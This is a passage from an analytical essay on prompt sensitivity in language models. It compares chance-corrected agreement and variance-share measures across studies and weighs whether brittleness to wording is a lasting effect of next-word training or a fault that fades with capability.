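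Romanou and colleagues had a related problem when annotators rated the quality of their paraphrases from 1 to 5. About 98% of the ratings were 4 or 5, which makes chance-corrected agreement hard to interpret even when the annotators largely agree. The researchers included some deliberately poor paraphrases, about 5% of the sample, partly to get the annotators to use the low end of the scale.

Even with plenty of questions, kappa may correct too much at high accuracy. In one common statistical model, each question has a difficulty and each new prompt or run adds a random shift, both drawn from normal distributions. An answer is right if the total exceeds a threshold. If the shifts make up a fifth of the total's variance, kappa is 0.59 at 50% accuracy but only 0.41 at 98%, even though the sensitivity is the same.

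Under the same statistical model, DeepSeek-R1's kappa of 0.50 at nearly 98% accuracy implies that the random pushes make up about 15% of the variance, while the distilled 7B model's kappa of 0.39 at 57% accuracy implies about 40%. DeepSeek-R1 would then be considerably steadier than its distilled version after all. Nobody has tested whether these assumptions suit exam questions, so the evidence on this pair is inconclusive. For the commercial models, the correction strengthens the evidence that lower sensitivity is more than a by-product of higher accuracy, because their kappas were high even at an accuracy that tends to lower kappa.

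### The share of variance that comes from prompts

The brittleness share that Romanou and colleagues calculate is closely related to kappa. Suppose a model answers each question under *J* prompts. Let *p*ᵢ be the fraction of those prompts under which it gets question *i* right, and let *a* be the average of *p*ᵢ over all questions. Then

*a*(1 − *a*) = average of (*p*ᵢ − *a*)² + average of *p*ᵢ(1 − *p*ᵢ).

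The left side is the total variance of the right-or-wrong results. The first term on the right comes from differences in difficulty between questions, and the second comes from differences between prompts on the same question. The two terms expand to (average of *p*ᵢ²) − *a*² and *a* − (average of *p*ᵢ²), which add up to *a* − *a*², the total variance. The brittleness share is the second term divided by this total.

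Kappa for more than two prompts (Fleiss' kappa) uses the probability that two different prompts disagree on a question. For question *i* this is 2*p*ᵢ(1 − *p*ᵢ) × *J*/(*J* − 1). The last factor is needed because the variance formula also counts pairs in which a prompt is compared with itself, and those can never disagree. The disagreement expected by chance is 2*a*(1 − *a*). Dividing the average disagreement by this and subtracting from 1 gives kappa, so

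brittleness share = (1 − κ) × (*J* − 1)/*J*.

In the five-question example near the start, three prompts gave a brittleness share of 56%, which corresponds to a kappa of 0.17. Calculating kappa directly from the 40% flip rate and the 48% expected by chance gives the same value.

#### Two papers with similar numbers

This formula lets us compare two papers, one by Romanou and colleagues and one by Hua and colleagues, that reach nearly opposite conclusions about how much prompts matter. Hua and colleagues report kappas for their 12 templates, based on the students' marks.

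| Benchmark in Hua and colleagues | Kappa | Implied brittleness share |
|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA | 0.79 | 19% |
| MATH | 0.79 | 20% |
| ARC-Challenge | 0.77 | 22% |
| NarrativeQA | 0.73 | 25% |
| OpenbookQA | 0.73 | 25% |
| GPQA | 0.67 | 30% |

The shares run from 19 to 30%, close to the just over a quarter that Romanou and colleagues found for commercial models. Romanou and colleagues call a quarter of the variance substantial, while Hua and colleagues call the equivalent kappa high agreement. Both descriptions are defensible, but they refer to about the same amount of variation.

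Hua and colleagues also report a kappa of 0.81 for all six benchmarks combined, which is higher than for any single benchmark. Combining easy and hard benchmarks adds variance between questions, so the share of variance from prompts falls to 17% even though no answer has changed. The figures for separate benchmarks are easier to compare with those of Romanou and colleagues, who also calculate variance within each benchmark before adding it up.

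The match could still be partly a coincidence. Only Romanou and colleagues damaged the words of the questions, which should produce more flips. The models differ too, since the students marked replies only from Gemma-2 and GPT-4.1-mini.

The papers' results still differ more for open models. Gemma-2, a small open model, had shares of 22 to 30%, while most of the open models that Romanou and colleagues tested had shares of about half. Harsher edits or the scoring method could explain the difference. Romanou and colleagues' software accepted only an option letter inside a particular tag, so it would have counted a correct answer outside the tag as wrong.

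### Separating the prompt from the run

Both papers ran each prompt once, so the part of the variance attributed to prompts also contains run-to-run variation. In an appendix, Romanou and colleagues give the split that would separate them:

total variance = differences between questions + differences between prompts on the same question + differences between runs of the same prompt.

Suppose that, on one question, a model is right in 90% of runs with prompt A and 50% with prompt B. Its average accuracy is 70%, so the total variance on that question is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. The variance between runs of the same prompt is 0.09 for A and 0.25 for B, an average of 0.17. The remaining 0.04 comes from the difference between the prompts. A researcher who ran each prompt only once would attribute the whole 0.21 to the wording, though about four fifths of it would occur even if the wording stayed the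 same.

Measuring the three parts requires a crossed design, in which the model answers every question under every prompt several times. If each prompt has *K* runs, the observed variance between the prompts' averages includes 1/*K* of the run-to-run variance, so researchers have to subtract that share. With two runs in the example above, the expected uncorrected variance between prompts would be 0.04 plus roughly half of 0.17, or about three times the true value.

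Studies that repeat the same prompt suggest that the run-to-run part can be large. *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (2026) ran models repeatedly on a programming benchmark and calculated the intraclass correlation, which is the share of the variance that lies between questions. It ranged from 0.59 to 0.95, so 5 to 41% of the variance came from repetition alone. The upper figure is larger than the whole brittleness share of the commercial models. However, these figures depend on the sampling temperature, and Romanou and colleagues ran Claude at temperature zero, where runs usually vary less.

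*ReasonBENCH* (2025) may not contradict this, although it attributes only 0.6 to 1.2% of the variance in its scores to repeat effects and leaves about a quarter unexplained. Its repeat effects appear to be changes in a model's overall performance from one run to the next. If one answer changes from right to wrong and another from wrong to right, the run's total stays the same and both changes count as unexplained variance. Much of the unexplained quarter may therefore be ordinary run-to-run variation in individual answers.

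#### A crossed design on exam questions

*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) varied questions, prompts, temperatures and models, with repeated runs. On MMLU, average accuracy ranged only from 83.9% to 85.3% across four prompts. Differences between questions made up about 80% of the variance, and terms involving prompts made up 2.7%.

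That doesn't contradict a brittleness share of a quarter, because Messing divides up the variance of the average score. Flips on individual questions largely cancel out in an average. Their contribution to the variance is divided by the number of questions times the number of prompts, so it is close to zero on a long test. The prompt effect that remains is mainly any tendency of one prompt to be better than another overall.

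When Messing repeated the analysis in log-odds, the prompts' share rose to 6.1%. We would expect a rise if scores near 85% had compressed the prompts' effect, though shares calculated on different scales aren't strictly comparable.

Messing also shows that a good design depends on its purpose. When estimating the average MMLU score on a fixed budget, running every question three times gave 1.6 to 2.4 times as much error as using the budget for more questions and then more prompts. Repeats add little to the precision of an average, but they are needed to separate the effect of prompts from variation between runs.

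### Comparisons that hold accuracy equal

The simplest way to avoid the ceiling is to use harder questions, so that even the strongest model is right only 50 to 70% of the time and a change of prompt can noticeably raise or lower its accuracy. But questions hard enough for the strongest model may leave a weaker one guessing, so the weaker model's accuracy looks steady across prompts.

Researchers can instead give each model a test at its own level, so that all of them score about 60%. The strong model then answers harder questions than the weak one, and answers to harder questions may be sensitive to wording for other reasons, such as the questions' length. Researchers can also select from a single large set the questions that each model gets right about 60% of the time. They should select the questions using different runs from those used to measure sensitivity. Otherwise, questions that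 landed near 60% by luck will move back towards their usual rate and make the comparison less clear.

Equivalence tests with a fixed margin, such as Ku's two percentage points, also allow a much larger underlying effect in a model with near-perfect accuracy. For GPT-5, a fall from 98.8% to 96.8% nearly triples its errors and is a fall of 1.0 in log-odds. The same fall in log-odds would take the distilled 7B model from 57% to about 33%. Passing the test still shows that a user would rarely notice the difference. A margin in log-odds would treat the two models more equally, but it would require far more questions when accuracy is near 100%, since only errors provide information there.

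Few studies from 2025 or 2026 adjust for accuracy. *Robustness as an Emergent Property of Task Performance* (2026) compares each model's robustness with that of a random baseline with the same success rate. Models were more robust than the baseline on every benchmark where the comparison was possible, by an average of 43.4% on IMDB (film reviews) and 62.9% on BoolQ. The rarity of random errors at high accuracy therefore cannot fully explain the models' robustness.

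This baseline is easy to beat, though, because a model will flip less often than it would with random errors whenever some questions are consistently harder for it than others. Even the distilled 7B model did so on the LSAT, with 308 flips instead of the 508 expected from random errors. Showing that stronger models are steadier than their accuracy predicts would require the margin over the baseline to grow with capability, and the results reported here don't establish that.

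The evidence on size is also weak. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) tested ten tuned models with 1.0 to 7.6 billion parameters and found no decrease in spread as size increased on SST-2, a test of whether models can tell positive film reviews from negative ones (rank correlation +0.26, *p* = 0.47). Model family seemed to matter more. Both Qwen models were among the steadiest on SST-2, and both Gemma models were among the least steady on ARC-Challenge. With only ten models, the study could have missed a moderate trend in either direction, and it didn't adjust the spread for accuracy.

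The brittleness share, which does take accuracy into account, does not clearly improve with size either. It was about half for most of the open models Romanou and colleagues tested, from 4 to 70 billion parameters. Rabanser and colleagues found that smaller agents were often at least as consistent between runs as larger ones. They suggest that larger models vary more because they have several ways to solve a task. A small agent that fails hard tasks every time would also look consistent.

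The advantage of the commercial models has better support, because it appears in the LSAT flips, in the brittleness shares and, among models of similar accuracy, in the padding results. Their developers disclose too little to show whether it comes from size, training or the software around the model. The evidence also comes from 2025 models. The best test for separating sensitivity from accuracy would give the leading models of 2026 difficult questions under several prompts, run each prompt repeatedly, and compare the results with those of older models at the same accuracy.

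## Is the remaining brittleness a permanent limit or a passing fault?

Nobody has shown that the remaining brittleness is permanent, but one source of it will probably last in a weaker form. Models trained to predict text do better when a task is familiar and its answer looks like ordinary writing, and reasoning training has reduced this tendency without removing it. A recent mathematical account of prompt sensitivity gives an upper bound on how much an answer's probability can change when the prompt changes, but doesn't show that the probability must change. Even a perfect model should be somewhat sensitive to wording, because wording often carries information about what the user wants.

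### The competing explanations

The view that brittleness fades as models become more capable is more often assumed than argued for. Romanou and colleagues call it the "scaling hypothesis" and dispute it, but they don't name anyone who holds it. Zhuo and colleagues came close to endorsing it in 2024, when they concluded that larger models are more robust. *StartLux-Decision* (October 2026) reports that its larger models were more consistent across related wordings.

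Hua and colleagues argued in September 2025 that prompt sensitivity comes largely from how researchers score answers. Two other groups look for the cause in the models themselves. McCoy, Yao and colleagues have argued since 2023 that training on text prediction leaves lasting weaknesses, and *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity* (Liu and Chu, 2026) attributes the problem to how models represent prompts internally.

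These explanations can all be partly right. Scoring could explain much of the variation between templates in small models, and training could explain some of the rest, with both effects shrinking as models improve. Romanou and colleagues' results are evidence against the claim that scale had already solved the problem by 2025, but we can't tell from them whether the brittleness will persist.

### Has careful prompting become unnecessary?

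If brittleness is fading, users should not need to word their prompts as carefully. The title of Khan's 2025 paper, *You Don't Need Prompt Engineering Anymore*, states the strongest version of this claim. Later results support only part of it. Giving a strong reasoning model a role or telling it to think harder now makes little difference on problems with a definite answer. But Zhang and Coston found in September 2026 that leaving out information still does a lot of harm, even with the newest models.

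In *Strategy-Induct*, Chen, Huang and Chen (2026) had a model read three sample questions without answers, suggest a strategy for each, and write a general instruction from the results. On 23 hard reasoning tasks, replacing a short task description with this instruction raised Llama 3.1 70B's accuracy from 82.1% to 89.0%. OpenAI's reasoning model o3-mini, at high effort, improved less, from 88.9% to 91.3%. Part of the difference is that o3-mini had less room to improve, but Llama's gain was still about twice as large in log-odds. Both models are old by the standards of late 2026, so the benefit may be smaller for current models.

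### Likely answers and familiar tasks

The best argument that some brittleness will last is that language models are trained to predict the next word of Internet text, so they should favour probable text even when probability has nothing to do with the task. McCoy, Yao and colleagues make this argument in a preprint, *Embers of Autoregression* (2023), where "autoregression" means next-word prediction. They compare the resulting weaknesses to human back pain, which biologists partly attribute to a body plan that evolved for walking on four legs.

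*Embers of autoregression show how large language models are shaped* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024) tested this on five models from that period, using 11 tasks such as sorting words and decoding simple ciphers. The table gives some of GPT-4's results.

| Task | Easier condition | Harder condition |
|---|---|---|
| Decode a cipher | Likely sentence as the answer: 51% | Unlikely answer: 13% |
| Reverse a list of words | Likely sentence as the answer: 97% | Unlikely answer: 53% |
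| Encode a sentence in a cipher | Likely sentence as the input: 21% | Unlikely input: 11% |
| Translate into Pig Latin | Common version of the rules: 42% | Rare version: 23% |

A shift cipher replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places along in the alphabet. Shifts of 12 and 13 are equally complex, but GPT-4 did much better with 13, which is over 100 times more common in Internet text.

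Bayes' rule shows how this could happen. Suppose a model is choosing between the right answer *R* and a similar wrong one *W*. Then

odds of *R* over *W* = (how much better *R* fits the prompt) × (how much more common *R* is as text).

If *R* fits the coded message 50 times better than *W* and is also five times more common, the odds are 250 to 1 in its favour. If *W* is instead 100 times more common than *R*, the odds are 2 to 1 against *R*, and the model will probably give the wrong answer. But if the model decodes more carefully, so that *R* fits 10,000 times better, the odds are 100 to 1 in favour of *R* despite its rarity. The preference for common text hasn't changed, but it now causes few errors. So the argument predicts a lasting bias but no minimum error rate. McCoy and colleagues similarly claim only that some tasks are harder for these models than others, not that the models can't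 do them.

The tests by McCoy and colleagues are also only indirect evidence about prompt sensitivity. Decoding two different sentences means answering two different questions, and the two versions of Pig Latin are different tasks. The encoding test comes closest to rewording a prompt, because the task stays the same and only the input becomes less usual. They found that the probability of the input mattered less than that of the output. Still, a prompt full of typing errors is very improbable text, so their argument fits the finding that such errors still make strong models perform worse.

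#### The retest on o1

In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) tested whether training a model to reason would remove these effects, and found that OpenAI's o1-preview showed a reduction in some of them. On the cipher, its accuracy ranged from 47% for the least likely answers to 92% for the most likely. Even the lowest figure was close to GPT-4's accuracy on likely sentences.

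However, the gap between likely and unlikely answers remained, at 38 points (1.9 in log-odds) for GPT-4 and 45 points (2.6 in log-odds) for o1-preview. This comparison covers only one task, and the probability ranges may not match exactly, but it suggests that o1-preview became better at decoding in general without losing much of its preference for likely text.

The familiarity of the task mattered much less than before. On five pairs of tasks, o1-preview scored about the same on the common and rare versions. For example, it scored 100% when forming acronyms from the first letter of each word and 99.9% when using the second. Scores this high could hide a difference, so McCoy and colleagues made two of the tasks harder. The model then did better on the common versions. When every word in a list began with "i", it was better at sorting the list into alphabetical order than into reverse order.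 When the answer was an unlikely sentence, it was better at decoding a cipher that shifted letters by 13 places than one that shifted them by 12.

The amount of reasoning showed the same tendency. The model used far more tokens to form acronyms from second letters, which is the rarer task, than from first letters, although its accuracy was almost identical.

McCoy and colleagues suggest two possible causes of the remaining weakness. A model could favour probable text as it writes each step, or it could favour a line of reasoning because the conclusion looks plausible. They propose adding components that don't rely on probability, such as a tool that runs code. A model that decodes a cipher by writing a short program doesn't have to guess which sentence is likely. The weakness could therefore disappear from a product even if it stayed in the model.

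#### Later reasoning models

Nobody appears to have repeated the full test on a later reasoning model. Chen and colleagues covered part of it by having models decode seven-letter words with all 25 possible shifts. With a short task description, o3-mini scored 98.4% at high reasoning effort, compared with 79.5% for GPT-4o and 44.2% for the 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. There were 25 words per shift, so o3-mini made about ten errors in 625 attempts and can't have had much difficulty with rare shifts in general. But the words all came from the most probable group, so the results don't show how o3-mini handles the unlikely answers that gave o1-preview trouble.

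In the same experiment, when a different prompt told o3-mini to choose a strategy before solving the problem, its score fell to 72% at low effort, 31% at medium and 25% at high. Chen and colleagues attribute the drop to answers in the wrong format. If so, the model was probably still decoding most of the words correctly, and the result is better evidence for Hua and colleagues' position than for a lasting weakness in reasoning.

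#### Familiar puzzles in disguise

Probability puzzles are a more recent test of whether models depend on familiar forms. *How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?* (Avena, Bet and Busoni, 2026) tested eight pairs of recent models, one model in each pair with written-out reasoning and one without. Accuracy averaged 96% on 50 textbook exercises and 59% on 20 counterintuitive ones. ChatGPT 5.4 Thinking did best on the counterintuitive set, at 84%. On selected classic paradoxes, performance fell by over 20% on average when the researchers disguised the story but kept the mathematics.

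One of their puzzles resembles the Monty Hall problem, in which a contestant picks one of three doors, the host opens another that hides no car, and the contestant does better to switch. In the new version, the doors hide a car, an ordinary sheep and a valuable sheep. The contestant wants the valuable sheep, but the host can't tell the two sheep apart. The host again avoids the car and reveals the ordinary sheep, so the contestant must have picked the valuable sheep or the car. The host was certain to reveal the ordinary sheep if the contestant had picked the valuable one, but would have done so only half the time if the contestant had picked the car. The first door is therefore right with a chance of 2 in 3, and it is better to stay. Several models gave the classic answer, which is to switch.

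This is good evidence that familiar forms still influence 2026 models. It is weaker evidence of how large that influence is, because there were few problems and some disguises may have made the problems harder. Stronger models also sometimes recognised the original puzzle despite the disguise. Models without written-out reasoning generally lost the most, which suggests that reasoning helps.

Two other tests found similar errors. *PHANTOM RECALL* (2025) turned 25 well-known logic puzzles into 149 altered versions with different solutions. Eleven leading models were nearly perfect on the originals but did worse than people on the altered versions, often repeating the original solution. In *BrainBench* (2026), a test of common sense, scores on questions that exploit a default assumption ranged from 7% for GPT-4o mini to 87% for a Claude Opus model with reasoning. Much of that weakness has therefore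 faded, but not evenly. On questions about negation and exceptions, GPT-5.4 with reasoning scored 47%, below GPT-4o mini's 73%. The scores are multiples of one fifteenth, so each may be based on as few as 15 answers, and GPT-4o mini's lead could be due to chance.

### A bound on how much an answer can change

Liu and Chu approach the question through mathematics. As a model processes a prompt, each layer represents it as a long list of numbers, called a hidden state. Let *h*₀ and *h*₁ be the hidden states for two prompts with the same meaning, and let *y* be the next token, usually the letter of the correct option. If the hidden states are close together, the change in the log-probability of *y* is approximately

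Δ log P(*y*) ≈ *g* · (*h*₁ − *h*₀).

Here *g* is the gradient, which gives the rate at which log P(*y*) changes as each number in *h*₀ changes. This is a first-order Taylor expansion, which treats a curved function as a straight line over a short distance. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality then gives an upper bound:

| Δ log P(*y*) | ≤ ‖*g*‖ × ‖*h*₁ − *h*₀‖.

The double bars stand for length, so as far as the approximation holds, the change can't exceed the length of the gradient times the distance between the hidden states. Liu and Chu calculated both at every layer of 11 models with up to 4 billion parameters. In Llama-3.2-3B, the distance grew from almost zero in the early layers to about 70 in the late ones. The gradient shrank, but by less, so the product of the two still rose.

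They contrast this with an image classifier, which gathers pictures of the same class closer together through most of its layers. They conclude that language models push prompts with the same meaning apart, which makes it hard to keep the difference in log-probability near zero.

#### Why a high bound doesn't mean a large change

An upper bound limits how large a change can be, but even when the bound is high, the actual change can be zero. The actual change is the bound multiplied by the cosine of the angle between the gradient *g* and the difference in hidden states. If the gradient has length 0.5 and the distance between the hidden states is 70, the bound is 35. If the two directions are perpendicular, the change is zero. Two random directions in a space of 3,000 dimensions are close to perpendicular, with a typical cosine of about 0.018, which would give a change of about 0.6. Liu and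 Chu would need a lower bound to show that sensitivity is unavoidable, and they don't offer one.

The approximation is also least certain where the argument relies on it most, because it assumes that the hidden states are close together, and a distance of 70 may be too large for a linear approximation to be accurate. Liu and Chu acknowledge that it may introduce errors. Some of the growth in distance may also come from the numbers in the hidden states getting larger in later layers, rather than from the states pointing in more different directions. For the image classifier, the researchers first scaled every state to the same length, so its distances aren't directly comparable.

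Even a real change in log-probability doesn't necessarily change the answer. If a new template halves the probability of all four option letters, the most probable letter stays the same. Several of the 12 templates in the study don't ask for a letter, so the probability of a letter as the next token depends heavily on layout. This dependence, the weakness of log-likelihood scoring described earlier, may explain why the template usually influenced the model's raw score for the letter more than the question did.

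#### Evidence from inside the models

Liu and Chu's experiments support the more modest conclusion that differences between hidden states carry the effect of wording to the output. They replaced the hidden state for one prompt with the state for the other, then let the model continue. In Qwen1.5-4B, the average difference in log-probability fell from 2.49 to 1.66 when they did this a quarter of the way through the layers, to 1.06 halfway and to 0.73 at three quarters. The typical gap between the two probabilities thus shrank from a factor of 12 to a factor of 2. The same pattern appeared in all 11 models.

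This intervention shows that the difference passes through the hidden states, which is unsurprising, since making two computations more alike midway should make their results more alike. The intervention doesn't show that training must produce different hidden states.

They also found that, within each model family, models with higher bounds had higher sensitivity scores on Zhuo and colleagues' measure. Each family had only two or three models, so this is weak evidence. Typing errors usually moved the hidden states of these small models further than paraphrases did. This fits Romanou and colleagues' finding that damaged words reduced the accuracy of much larger models more than paraphrases did.

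### The case for fading

The argument that the remaining brittleness will fade rests on three claims: that greater capability reduces brittleness, that training on varied prompts can remove more of it, and that nothing prevents the remaining errors from becoming negligible.

*StartLux-Decision* supports the first claim with models that estimate the probability that an answer is right. Even with reasoning turned off, removing a sentence that supported the answer lowered its probability by 0.29 to 0.61 on average, while adding an irrelevant sentence or removing a distracting paragraph changed the average by less than 0.015. Larger rises and falls on individual questions could have cancelled out in these averages.

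*The Paradox of Robustness* (2026) tested whether an emotional story would change decisions that should follow fixed rules. It found no significant effect on two reasoning models, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1. The combined estimate was a shift of −1.4 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from −9.3 to 6.5. That interval is wide enough to include a moderate effect, but the shift was exactly zero within each of the nine scenarios.

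Longer reasoning doesn't always help. In *On Emotion-Sensitive Decision Making of Small Language Model Agents* (2026), 18 of 23 models were more affected by emotion when they reasoned step by step. The effect on Qwen3 also grew with the length of its reasoning, perhaps because an early bias could build up with each step. This link was small but statistically reliable. *Trust, but Don't Verify* found that models' failure to notice impossible statistics was present before they began to reason. Reasoning did not correct this failure, since it can correct an error only if the model has some reason to look for it.

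The second claim has some support from small models. Training on many templates left large gaps in Sadrieh's experiments, but Sun and colleagues greatly narrowed the gap between familiar and new instructions in one model by penalising differences between its outputs for paraphrases. Their result also counts against Liu and Chu's suggestion that models can only learn each version of a prompt separately. Nobody has shown that such training protects a leading model against kinds of edit it has not seen. Other results suggest this could be difficult, since combinations of many words stayed unstable even in larger models, and damaged words lowered log-odds about as much for accurate models as for inaccurate ones.

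The third claim is true, since none of the arguments above establishes a minimum level of brittleness. But that doesn't mean developers will soon make brittleness negligible, and what counts as negligible depends on the use. If a harmless change of wording causes an error once in 1,000 answers, a person asking a single question can ignore it, but an agent that takes 1,000 steps, each with the same independent risk, has a 63% chance of making at least one such error.

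### Sensitivity that should remain

A good model should respond to wording when wording is evidence of what the user means. Suppose 40% of people who ask "Who won the football last night?" mean soccer and the rest mean American football. Among those who write "colour" elsewhere in their message, 90% might mean soccer. A model that always assumed American football would be wrong for nine in ten of those users. If it took the spelling into account, it would give different answers to the same question but be right more often.

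In general, if a prompt could have several meanings,

P(answer | prompt) = Σ P(answer | meaning) · P(meaning | prompt), summed over the possible meanings.

Training can make a model nearly certain of the answer once the prompt's meaning is clear. It can also teach the model which meanings are common, but it can't supply a fact that the user left out. When two meanings are almost equally likely, a slight change of wording can change the answer. Li and colleagues' shopping agents, for example, usually broke a tie in favour of the preference stated first.

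A model can still avoid some of this variation by asking what the user meant or by answering under both meanings. Its reply then stays the same whichever meaning it would otherwise have chosen. An agent that has to act without asking can't do this. A model's answers can also vary without being wrong when a request has several good answers, such as a request to name a café.

None of this justifies changing an answer when someone puts brackets around the option letters in an exam question, because the brackets carry no information about the answer. Hints fall in between. Avena and colleagues added a wrong answer to their probability problems as the user's own opinion, which lowered accuracy by 11% relative to the original score. A wrong answer with a flawed argument written by the researchers lowered it by 7%, and one with a mistaken solution from another model lowered it by 34%. A model can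 reasonably take a plausible argument more seriously than a number alone, but these problems can be solved without the hint, so a competent model should find the mistake. Writing out the reasoning did not clearly protect models from the hints.

Human reasoning isn't perfectly consistent either. According to *Response Variability and Stability in Human Reasoning* (2026), people's answers to logic problems vary from one trial to the next because of context, problem order and lapses in attention. When researchers retested people a week later, their answers shifted towards the logically correct ones. Some inconsistency is therefore compatible with competent reasoning. The comparison supports only that conclusion, because people can learn from the first test, while a model that runs the same prompt again usually retains nothing from the first run.

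### Observations that would decide the question

The most direct check on the argument from text prediction would be to repeat the o1 test on the leading models of 2026 without letting them run code. The questions would have to be hard enough to keep accuracy well below 100%. The bias would look like a lasting result of training if the gap in log-odds between likely and unlikely answers stayed about the same while overall accuracy rose, and like a fault that developers are gradually removing if the gap shrank with each generation. Counting reasoning tokens would help with tasks that the models always get right.

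Researchers could test whether training can remove brittleness by training two copies of one model, with typing errors, new layouts and paraphrases added to the data for only one, and then testing both on kinds of edit that neither had seen. If the copy trained on the added edits did better, that would suggest it had learned to ignore superficial changes to prompts in general. If it improved only on the kinds of edit in its training data, developers would have to find and fix each weakness separately, and some brittleness would probably remain for as long as users kept finding new ways to write.

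If Hua and colleagues' measurement explanation is right, most of the effect in these experiments should disappear when a reliable judge reads the replies and researchers subtract the variation between repeated runs. The test should include pairs of prompts that people agree mean exactly the same thing, and pairs in which the difference in wording gives a real clue about what the user wants. A model free of brittleness would change its answers only for the second kind.
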